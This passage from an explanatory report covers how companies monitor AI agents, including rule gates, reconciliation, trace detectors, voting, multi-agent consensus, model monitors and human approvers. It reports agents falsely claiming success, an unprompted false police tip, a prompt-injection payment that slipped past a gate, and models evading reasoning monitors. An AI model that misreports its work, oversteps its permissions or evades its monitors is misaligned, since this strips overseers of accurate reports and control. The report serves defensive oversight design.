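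*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a rule language for agents that works in a similar way. Each rule specifies an event, a condition and a response, which may be to stop, ask the user or run a predefined action. In one example, the user must confirm any transfer of money to someone who is not a family member. A request to send $100 to Bob goes through if the agent picks the sender's son, but needs confirmation if it picks an employee who is also called Bob.

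The rules stopped more than 90% of unsafe code runs and kept self-driving systems within traffic law in every scenario tested, with delays measured in milliseconds. Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model did less well, preventing law-breaking in five of eight driving scenarios. In robot tasks, about 96% of the alarms from o1's rules were correct, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. This evidence comes from an older model, but it suggests that an organisation that lets a model write its rules should expect missed hazards more than false alarms.

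### After the refund

In 1984 Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out what became known as the end-to-end principle. Their main example was copying a file between two computers. The network can check the data on every link, but the file may still become corrupted in a computer's memory or on its disc. The only way to confirm that the transfer worked is to compare the finished copy with the original.

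"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network that checked data on each link but not inside the machines that joined the links. One of those machines occasionally swapped two bytes. Programmers trusted the network's checks and repeatedly sent an operating system's source files through the faulty machine. The owners had to compare the damaged files with old printouts by hand.

For the refund agent, "request accepted" is a check on only one link. The provider may accept a refund on Monday and have it returned on Thursday because the customer has closed the card account. The end-to-end check is whether the right customer received the right amount for the right item. Saltzer, Reed and Clark still saw a use for intermediate checks, which catch many errors sooner and with less work, but these checks can't replace the final one.

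Reconciliation compares the agent's account of its work with independent records. Each morning, the shop can match yesterday's refunds in the agent's log with the payment provider's statement to find any that the agent reported but the provider never made. The comparison should start from customers' requests rather than the agent's log, because the agent may have received an error message, told the customer "your refund is on its way" and logged no refund.

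The shop can also check with the customer, using a separate mail system to say which item it has refunded and how much money to expect, and to ask for a reply if anything is wrong. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, offers some indirect evidence that involving a second party helps. Agents falsely claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani treats the customer's ability to check as a hypothesis for the lower rate, because only one domain had this feature and it differed from the others in other ways.

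Planted cases are orders whose correct outcome staff already know, mixed in with the real ones. If a fault affects every refund, the first planted order reveals it. If it affects 2% of refunds at random, ten planted orders a day have an 18% chance of revealing it on a given day and an 89% chance over eleven days. Planted cases would quickly have revealed the payments agent's slipped row. If the company had listed a dummy supplier with a bank account the company controlled, the payment for a £1 invoice would have gone to the supplier above it on the list, and the account would have stayed empty.

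| Check on the refund agent | Catches | Misses | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission list | Actions beyond authority, such as a bank transfer | Misuse of a permitted tool | Before the refund |
| Value and rate limits | Very large refunds and rapid repetition | Errors of ordinary size | Before the refund |
| Preconditions | Refunds on a stranger's order | The wrong item in the right order | Before the refund |
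| Invariant on price paid | Duplicate full refunds | Wrong refunds below the price paid | As the agent requests the refund |
| Budgets | Endless repetition | A few wrong refunds | When the allowance runs out |
| Reconciliation with the provider | False reports of success | Wrong refunds that both sides recorded | Next morning |
| Reconciliation with the warehouse | Refunds for the wrong item | Errors on orders with nothing to return | When the parcel arrives, about a week later |
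| Confirmation from the customer | Missing or insufficient refunds, and false reassurance | Errors in the customer's favour | Hours to weeks later |
| Planted orders | Faults affecting every refund of a planted kind | Rare faults, and kinds nobody planted | Usually within a day |

Suppose a customer has bought a desk lamp for £40 and a floor lamp for £140 in one order, and wants to return the desk lamp. The agent asks whether to refund "the lamp" to the original card. The customer agrees, and the agent refunds £140.

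This refund passes every rule. The agent used a permitted tool, the amount was under £200, the customer owned the order and confirmed the refund, and the total was below the £180 paid. The provider's statement matches the agent's log because the provider carried out the agent's instruction. The customer gained £100 and may not report it. The only record that contradicts the refund is the warehouse's scan of a desk lamp a week later. The shop could require that scan before paying refunds, but honest customers would then wait a week for their money, so it might reasonably require the scan only for refunds above £100.

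Yu and colleagues recorded a similar case. They tested their gate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which the material an agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. In the banking tasks, the gate blocked every payment to the attacker's account. But in eight of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the planted payment to someone the account holder had paid before, which the policy allowed. The gate also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the payee's account number appeared only in the bill, and loosening the rule to allow that payment would have helped the attacker too.

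### Detecting failures from traces

When a company has no independent record, it can look for signs of failure in the agent's trace, the log of its messages and tool calls. Researchers train a statistical detector on past traces, then test whether it can distinguish failed runs from successful ones.

*Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (Pathak, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) labelled traces from a stock-market assistant and a research-writing assistant as anomalous if the run produced an error, called any agent or tool more than once, or departed from the path an expert expected. Advani's detector used the frequency of words and phrases to look for false claims of success in customer-service traces. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) measured how much the model's internal activity in each run differed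 from its activity in known successful runs.

Failures were common in the test data, which makes the detectors look better than they would if failures were rare. The last column below therefore applies each detector's measured rates to an agent that fails in 1% of runs. Some of the rates are calculated from other figures in the studies.

| Study and data | Failures detected | Successful or normal runs wrongly flagged | Share of alerts that would be right if 1% of runs failed |
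|---|---|---|---|
| Pathak and colleagues, stock-market assistant | 425 of 438 (97%) | 1 of 271 (0.4%) | 73% |
| Pathak and colleagues, writing assistant | 85 of 86 (99%) | 6 of 49 (12%) | 8% |
| Advani, customer service | 72% | About 5% | 12% |
| Naagarajan and Streif, customer service | About 63% | 10% | 6% |

The 73% depends on a single false alarm, so it could easily be much lower. Pathak and colleagues also made the task easier by defining any run that repeats a tool as anomalous, even if its answer is right, because their detectors relied heavily on the number of steps and tools in a run. The anomalies they missed were mostly short runs that had drifted off course without repeating a tool or producing an error.

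Naagarajan and Streif's results are mainly about agents that stop. In one set of 596 failures, the agent took an action that put the goal out of reach in only 66, and in the rest it gave up or handed the task back. Their method worked less well on arithmetic problems, where failing meant giving a confident wrong answer. It also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually don't have.

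These detectors don't transfer well. Given one false success and one real success from new tasks in familiar domains, Advani's simplest detector ranked them correctly 85% of the time, where chance is 50%. Accuracy fell to 70% when the detector moved between airline and retail work, and 50 to 100 labelled examples of each outcome raised it to around 80%. Naagarajan and Streif's detector needs recalibrating whenever the agent changes.

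At a realistic failure rate, most alerts would probably be false, so trace detectors are better suited to choosing which runs to review than to stopping an agent. Suppose the shop can review 18 of its 180 daily refunds. Using a detector to pick them should find more errors than picking at random, but the shop should still pick a few at random to find failures that the detector overlooks. (Asking a second language model to judge the trace is a different method with its own evidence.)

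### Matching the monitoring to the agent

Running every check on every agent would be expensive. In September 2025, *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposed using three factors to decide how much monitoring an agent needs. People from universities, civil society and companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft wrote the report.

- Stakes are how serious a failure could be. Access to financial data counts as high, and scheduling or summarising as low.
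- Reversibility is how easily someone can undo an action. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, and work in a test environment as reversible.
- Affordances are what the agent's design lets it do. An agent that chooses its own tools and remembers past sessions has more than one with a fixed procedure.

An agent needs stronger monitoring when the stakes are higher, its actions are harder to reverse, or it has more freedom. This monitoring should be layered, with checks before actions, during them and across steps. The refund agent's payments are hard to reverse, so it needs strict checks before each one. It has only three tools, so a short list of rules can cover most of what it does. An agent with the same access to money and a web browser would need much more monitoring of its whole run.

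The categories can overlap. Partnership on AI lists writing website content as low-stakes and creating legal liability through communications as high-stakes. An agent that writes the shop's returns page could do both if it promised refunds the shop never meant to offer. A reviewer should classify an agent by the worst thing it can do rather than by its usual task.

Madhulika Srikumar, the report's first author, and Nguyen (2026) argue in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* that engineering budgets rather than risk currently determine what companies monitor. They recommend recording selectively and concentrating on high-stakes agents. They cite as a model Anthropic's filters for harmful output, whose computing overhead fell from 23% to about 1% once Anthropic ran a light check on all traffic and the more compute-intensive analysis only on suspicious traffic.

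Selective recording is sensible for an agent's reasoning steps but risky for its effects. The shop could keep one conversation in 20 in full, but it needs to record every refund, if only in one line, or reconciliation will have gaps.

Srikumar and Nguyen also address the objection that companies should restrict agents rather than monitor them. They reply that restrictions depend on someone predicting the failure, so monitoring is needed for failures nobody predicted. This is a good reason to use both, though rules-based monitoring also depends on prediction. The end-to-end check depends on it least, because it requires only a definition of the right outcome.

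### How the checks fail

Staff often loosen a limit after a false alarm and never tighten it again. Suppose the shop raises its daily budget to £40,000 for the January returns season. By March, normal refunds are back to £8,000 a day, so the budget would allow about 700 unjustified refunds of £45 every day. A limit tied to something that should vary with refunds, such as the number of parcels returned, would fall automatically as returns fell.

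Logs are weak evidence when the agent or its own software writes them. If the refund tool records "refunded" before the provider replies and the refund then fails, every later check against that log will wrongly show that it succeeded. Logs may also be incomplete. Partnership on AI found in *The Observability Gap in AI Agents* that software frameworks for building agents do not consistently produce the records needed to monitor those agents. Gradient Flow's *Are Your AI Agents Flying Blind in Production?* recommends also recording at the operating-system level, which captures the programs an agent starts, the files it opens and its network connections, even when the framework logs none of them.

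The company that runs the agent can also alter records. In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) propose a notarised transcript of the agent's exchange with an outside service, which lets a third party verify what the service sent. Notarised calls typically took less than three times as long as direct ones. The transcript would show whether the payment provider confirmed a refund, but not whether the refund was for the right lamp. It also gives no protection if the company withholds it.

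Rules become outdated when the work changes. AWS's *Operational recovery and consumption monitoring* warns of "silent drift" when a company approves changes to an agent on technical grounds while its business rules change separately. For example, if the shop gives its agent a new tool for issuing store credit, but the £200 limit and the daily budget count only card refunds, the agent can issue £500 of credit without triggering either.

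The effect of such a gap depends on how the permission list is written. If it lists what the agent may do, the software blocks the new tool until somebody adds it, and staff hear about the problem from customers within a day. If it lists what the agent may not do, the new tool works immediately and without limits. Claude was working from a list of prohibited actions when it sent the police the false murder tip. Lists of permitted actions cause more interruptions, but those interruptions make out-of-date rules easy to notice.

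## Checking an agent with a second model or a vote

The refund for the wrong lamp passed every rule because the rules checked amounts, names and permissions, and the mistake was about meaning. If the customer complained about the desk lamp in the first email, a second language model given both that email and the £140 refund might have detected the mismatch.

Companies get a second opinion on an agent's work in two ways. In a vote, several agents work on the same case separately and ordinary software compares their answers. In monitoring, one agent does the work while another model reads the record of it and raises an alarm if something looks wrong.

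Checking an agent with a second model and taking a vote among several models both depend on the models failing in different cases. Neither would have caught the payments agent's slipped row if every model had used the same database.

### What a vote can gain

The following calculation is this report's own. Suppose three models each decide whether to approve a refund, each is wrong in 5% of cases, and the shop follows the majority. If their errors are independent, exactly two models are wrong in 0.71% of cases (3 × 0.05² × 0.95) and all three in about 0.01%, so the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time.

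If 30% of each model's errors are common to all three, the models are wrong together in 1.5% of cases. In the other 98.5%, each model has an error rate of about 3.6%, and two or more happen to err together in a further 0.4% of all cases. The majority is therefore wrong about 1.9% of the time, which is still much better than the 5% error rate of a single model but more than double the vote's error rate if the errors were independent.

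Requiring all three models to agree doesn't solve this. Because they share some errors, they agree on a wrong answer in 1.5% of cases, compared with one in 8,000 if their errors were independent. The shop would also have to send about 10% of its refunds to a clerk because the models disagreed.

Adding more models leaves the 1.5% untouched as well. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar floor exists when dependence is a matter of degree. In its mathematical model, each answer depends partly on something that affects every model, such as the difficulty of the case, and partly on each model's own luck. As the number of models grows, the error rate of the vote approaches

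Φ(Φ⁻¹(*e*) / √ρ)

where *e* is each model's error rate, ρ is the correlation between the underlying scores that determine whether each model errs, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With *e* at 5% and ρ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of models would be wrong 1% of the time.

### Programs written separately

Engineers tried the same idea on conventional software decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority result. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

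Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in about 1% of the tests. If the programs failed independently, two or more should have failed together in about 126 tests, given their individual failure rates. This happened in 1,255 tests, and in two of those, eight programs failed at once.

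The students had worked separately, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases.

Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, but not that it is useless. They also described systems that run two versions of a program and stop when the versions disagree. On the Airbus A310, the control system for the slats and flaps disconnects if its two programs differ by too much for too long, and the crew can land safely without it. On railways around Gothenburg, the signals turn red when the programs disagree. This design turns many wrong outputs into stops, but an error common to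 both programs still gets through.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI agents. They varied the agent software, the model and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. In the million-test run, two or more of these programs failed together 429 times, against about 115 expected. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from several companies' agents and in all three languages.

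Voting still cut the average number of failures per million tests from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, which Ron and colleagues call the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. Much of the gain came from one program that any two sound partners would outvote. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures by the 48 programs. Voting was much less effective against the shared mistakes. The 95th percentile, which only one in 20 programs or groups exceeded, was 429 failures for single programs and 419 for groups of three.

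A larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), found a modest gain from voting. It collected solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models and discarded those that failed basic tests. Of the rest, 88% were fully correct on average, and voting raised this to 90% with three programs and 91% with five. The three-program vote gave 43% of the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently, or 27% when all three came from the same model. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values, where a second opinion would be most useful. The models were mostly small or old, so the overlap may differ for current ones.

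Changing the instructions made almost no difference in that study, even when Nogueira and colleagues asked for unconventional solutions. A company that runs one model with three different prompts should therefore not assume that the three answers are independent.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes, which limits their value as independent checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

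The effect can be stronger in a specialised field. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models gave the right answer, but the majority was right on only 84.3%.

A standard formula converts this overlap into a number of "effective" votes. If *n* models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they carry about as much information as

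*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families that judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, which gives 2.2 effective votes. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of that quality would have been right in 99.99% of such cases. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Some of the "errors" are therefore sentences on which people disagree too, which makes this a harsher test than checking a bank account number.

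More recent models also have this problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two AI-written responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Their error correlation was 0.56, which makes their three votes equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes.

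| Test | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, nine models, MNLI language questions | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli, nine models, SNLI language questions | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli, nine models, AlphaNLI language questions | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, three models | About 93% | 93.3% |

The comparison is slightly unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. A company that has not marked them may still want a vote to guard against having picked a poor model. Once it knows which model is best, using that model alone is cheaper and, on these figures, usually at least as accurate.

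Mixing strong and weak models makes their errors more independent but can lower accuracy. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation between the errors of leading models and those of small open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and the mixed group's majority was right in 91.5% of cases, compared with 93.3% for three leading models.

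Voting works better when there are many possible wrong answers. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win even if fewer than half the models find it, as long as the wrong answers are scattered. For example, models that misread an account number on a blurred scan will probably produce different numbers, so their errors rarely form a majority. The advantage disappears when a faulty database gives every model the same wrong number.

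A supplier who offers "three models from three vendors" has not shown that the models' errors are independent. A company can test this by running the models on cases whose answers it already knows. In the earlier calculation, a sample of 1,000 refunds would contain about 15 that all three models got wrong. If the errors were independent, there would probably be none.

### Groups of agents that have to agree

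In a simple vote, the agents never see one another's answers, but some designs let them discuss a case until they agree. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested this with a deliberately easy task. Each agent received a number between 0 and 50, and the group had to settle on any one of those numbers. In every round the agents saw one another's proposals and could change their own. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

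Only 41.6% of 600 runs with no faulty agents ended in a valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Groups of 16 did worse than groups of four. When the instructions mentioned that some agents might be malicious, the larger model's success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1%, although none were malicious.

Most of the failures were timeouts. Agreement on an invalid number was rare, even when Berdoz and colleagues added agents told to disrupt the group. This counts against the view that agents mainly fail active. If such a group had to approve a payment, it would usually fail by leaving an invoice unpaid rather than by sending money to a stranger.

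The evidence is limited to two small models from one family, playing a game in which no agent had a preference about the winning number. The surrounding software imposed the time limit, and without it some of these groups might have kept exchanging messages indefinitely while every agent appeared to be working.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, found the opposite failure, in which the group reaches a wrong answer and delivers it. In one experiment, four agents running GPT-5.6-sol each solved every one of a set of competition mathematics problems on their own. They then shared answers with three faulty agents that supplied wrong ones, using an existing method that relies on each agent's stated confidence. The faulty agents reported 100% confidence, and after the discussion a majority of the sound agents was right on only 10% of the problems.

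Lee and colleagues propose that each agent score the answers it receives and ignore the senders' stated confidence. The agent discards up to three answers that score lower than its own, then reconsiders its answer in light of the rest. After six rounds, the majority of sound agents was right on 93.3% of the problems, up from 10%. However, a simple majority vote on the seven original answers would have been right every time, because four of the seven were correct. The discussion also takes 91 model calls per problem, compared with seven for the vote. Discussion helped more in other tests, where weaker agents could learn from stronger ones. All the tests used seven or nine agents, one kind of attack and questions with a single answer, so they provide little evidence about agents that use tools.

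The two studies used different rules for ending a discussion, which probably explains much of the contrast. Berdoz and colleagues required two-thirds of the agents to vote to stop, so a confused group ran out of time. Lee and colleagues took whatever answers the agents had after six rounds, so a misled group still produced one. A reviewer should therefore check what the software does when the agents don't agree. If it takes the most popular answer anyway, the group can act wrongly when it could have stopped.

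The classical guarantees for reaching agreement despite faulty participants, such as the rule that fewer than a third may be faulty, don't carry over directly to language models. They depend on every non-faulty participant following the algorithm exactly, and a language model only tends to follow its instructions. In Berdoz's game without faulty agents, ordinary programs could all have agreed after one round by adopting the lowest number proposed.

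The guarantees also hold only if the number of faulty participants stays within a limit. If every agent uses the same model or database, a single bad input can make all of them faulty. Engineers can have the models only supply answers and use conventional software to exchange and count them. This restores the guarantee that the agents will agree if the number of faulty ones stays within the limit, but they may still agree on the wrong account.

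### One model watching another

As with the trace detectors in the previous section, most of a monitor's alarms are false when wrong actions are rare. The following calculation, also this report's own, shows how much work these alarms create. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, while a monitor detects 95% of wrong actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of correct ones.

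| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Correct actions | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

The monitor raises 1,094 alarms, and fewer than 9% are real. For half of them to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. A supplier who quotes only a detection rate therefore omits the false-alarm rate, which determines most of the workload. A long run of false alarms also affects how people treat the next alarm.

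A second monitor could check the alarms before anyone sees them, but shared errors would weaken this check just as they weaken a vote. If the second monitor had the same rates as the first and its errors were independent, it would pass on 90 real alarms and 10 false ones. If it repeated half of the first monitor's false alarms, more than 500 false alarms would remain, and only about 15% of the alarms passed on would be real.

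The 95% detection rate in this example may also be too high. Advani, whose simple detector of false success reports is described in the previous section, also tested five language models as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the ranking test used for that detector, no judge was right more than about 65% of the time. For the same number of alarms, the simple detectors caught four to eight times as many false successes as the best judge.

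Advani traces the problem to confident language. When an agent wrote "your refund has been processed", the judges were more likely to rate the work as done, whether or not it was. But the judges did no better than 65% even when Advani removed the closing message or gave them the full task specification. In a second set of tests, the judges saw only the agent's calls to other software, and they tended to treat long, complex activity as a sign of success. Newer models may be better judges, but a company that can check the refund against the payment provider's statement should do that before using any model as a judge.

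*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on a harder task. The monitors read records of real programming sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to one of the agent's decisions, and had to identify the decision that needed checking. In one example, an agent cleaning up a session was about to delete data that the user wanted to keep. None of the eight models scored above 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision.

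Sun and colleagues improved most of the scores by organising the evidence first. Conventional software groups each request with the agent's actions and response, and keeps a link to the original record. This raised Claude Sonnet 5's score from 0.38 to 0.48. The links also let a person check the monitor's claim without reading the whole session.

Making a monitor stricter can reduce false alarms, but it will then miss more failures. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that watches an agent's steps for patterns of repetition. At its strictest setting, it raised no false alarms on a set of programming runs and caught 11.3% of the failures. A setting like this suits an automatic stop. The false-alarm result needs some caution, because the study's other figures imply that about 84% of those runs were failures, which left few successful runs on which a false alarm could occur.

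Some models have also become better at evading monitors that read their reasoning. A monitor should therefore have access to the agent's actions and to records the agent can't change, as well as the agent's own account.

The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing. If its connection to the model breaks, the alarms stop, and a day with no alarms looks like a day with no errors. To guard against this, the shop can have the payment software hold each refund until the monitor returns a result. It can also plant a few wrong refunds and count how many the monitor flags. In the example above, the monitor should raise about 1,000 alarms a day, so a day with none would be a good reason to suspend the agent.

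## Relying on people to notice

The shop's software sends its hardest cases to people: the monitor's alarms, the disputed votes and the refunds above a limit. Many governance documents also depend on someone noticing that a system has gone wrong. How well this works depends on what that person can see and when.

- An approver sees an action before it happens. At the shop, this might be a clerk who has to click "allow" before a refund goes out.
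- A supervisor watches several agents and steps in when something looks wrong.
- A user or outsider meets the result, like a customer whose refund never arrives.

The approver can still prevent the harm but may know only what the agent has proposed, while the customer, who knows which lamp they returned, finds the error after the money has been transferred.

### Automation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias as a tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. People may follow wrong advice or miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

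Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 40 mammograms with a rating suggested by an AI, and deliberately made 12 of the suggestions wrong. According to the summary in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), wrong suggestions cut the rate of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. All of them had the mammogram, the evidence they needed to reject the suggestion.

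Other studies found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a right answer with a wrong one in 38 (7% of the total). Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates worse. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the total includes cases where the AI was right.

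*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people doing an identification task dropped their first answer to follow wrong AI advice. The rate was 9.0% for members of the public and 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. The experiment did not test whether people miss problems that the AI fails to mention, which would be closer to watching an agent that reports no exceptions.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, and the effect was weaker or absent when experts did tasks similar to their usual work. Experienced clerks may therefore be less prone to it, although the radiologists were experts too.

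The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. So a shop encourages its clerks to approve refunds if they can approve one with a single click but must write a paragraph to refuse it.

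### Approving actions one by one

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. This could mean that they approve without looking, or that they review carefully and most of the commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they read the plans more closely. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed.

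An experiment gives better evidence of approval fatigue, the decline in people's attention as they review more requests. A research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

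Anthropic then tested the same commands with auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether to block each action. The breakdown below uses Anthropic's published totals.

| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved the command |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The classifier alone blocked 937 commands. Adding the testers' decisions would have raised the total to only 943, because testers caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. A human approver on top of an automated check may therefore add much less protection than one would expect from an organisation chart.

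Anthropic published these results to support making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. But they knew someone was evaluating them, although not on what, which might have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because the two groups of sessions may have involved different work and a model graded the harm.

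A clerk who has to approve all 180 of the shop's daily refunds would probably be approving them with little scrutiny by the fiftieth. If a framework's main protection is that "a human approves every action", a reviewer should ask how many actions each person approves and refuses in a day, and when anyone last tested whether they would refuse a bad one.

### Watching several agents

In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes running three or four coding sessions at once and checking in when needed. For work that affects other teams, the engineer goes back to reviewing each item. This division of attention is sensible, but one person's habit is weak evidence of how many errors it catches.

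A supervisor who depends on alarms may have little time for each. One person working an eight-hour day could spend about 26 seconds on each of the monitor's 1,094 daily alarms.

Aviation has longer experience of people supervising several automated systems. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025), a presentation given in December, presents the findings of a study in which Rayo and colleagues re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents. David Woods, a researcher at Ohio State University, studies how people and automation work together.

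An automated system can hide another system's malfunction. Suppose an engine gradually loses thrust, which pulls the aircraft to one side. The autopilot compensates, so the aircraft flies straight and the crew notice little wrong. When the autopilot can no longer compensate and disconnects, the crew take over an aircraft that is already rolling. Rayo and colleagues found that such compensation can carry an aircraft into unusual states that are even harder to recover from.

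In an office, a payments agent could start paying invoices twice while a second agent tops up the company's current account from its savings whenever the balance runs low. A supervisor watching that balance would see nothing unusual until the savings ran out.

Automation can also counteract or override the crew's attempts to recover, as MCAS did when it pushed the nose down again. Similarly, a clerk might correct a supplier's bank details by hand and believe the problem is solved, but a nightly program then copies the wrong ones back from the database. Anyone who may have to intervene therefore needs a list of the programs that can change the same record.

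Other findings were that too many alerts could bury the important one, and that the crew could be unsure which system had authority over which function. Misbehaving automation could also speed up events, leaving the crew less time to work out what was wrong. Woods adds that people who monitor "automation that is monitoring automation" need to see new kinds of information. A supervisor reading a second model's alarms about the first is in this position.

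These cases explain how supervision fails but not how often, since Rayo and colleagues studied only flights on which something had gone wrong.

### The Horizon case

People can notice an error at once and still fail to get anyone to act on it. In 1999, the UK Post Office began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. Subpostmasters, who ran most of the branches, saw shortfalls on their screens that they could not explain. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as missing money and pursued the subpostmasters for it.

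Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from Horizon, a computer system that was not operating properly. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. Detection took years because the people who could act did not believe those who had noticed the problem.

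The law made it easier to disbelieve subpostmasters. Under a 1984 statute, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before they could rely on its records. Parliament repealed that requirement with effect from 2000, a change the Post Office had supported. Courts have since applied a common-law presumption that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. *Computer says guilty* (Green, 2023) explains that a recorded shortfall then counted as evidence of a real one unless the defendant could show that the computer was at fault. Subpostmasters had little chance of showing this because they had no access to the software or its error logs.

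The presumption's role is disputed. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist who has followed the case writes that, as far as he knows, nobody quoted the presumption in proceedings against a subpostmaster. It may have mattered more as a habitual assumption among lawyers and investigators than as a rule they cited.

The presumption still stands. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on it in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption, but withdrew it because the minister preferred to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who supported the amendment, told the House of Lords that France, Germany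 and India had stricter requirements for computer evidence.

The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the criminal court rules, discussed the matter on 1 May. Its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) note the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked correctly. The concern is fair, since almost every prosecution now involves some computer record. The committee approved draft changes for consultation with peers, but its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes them as encouraging compliance with existing conditions, so they would probably leave the presumption in place. The committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, do not change the part of the rules that the draft would amend.

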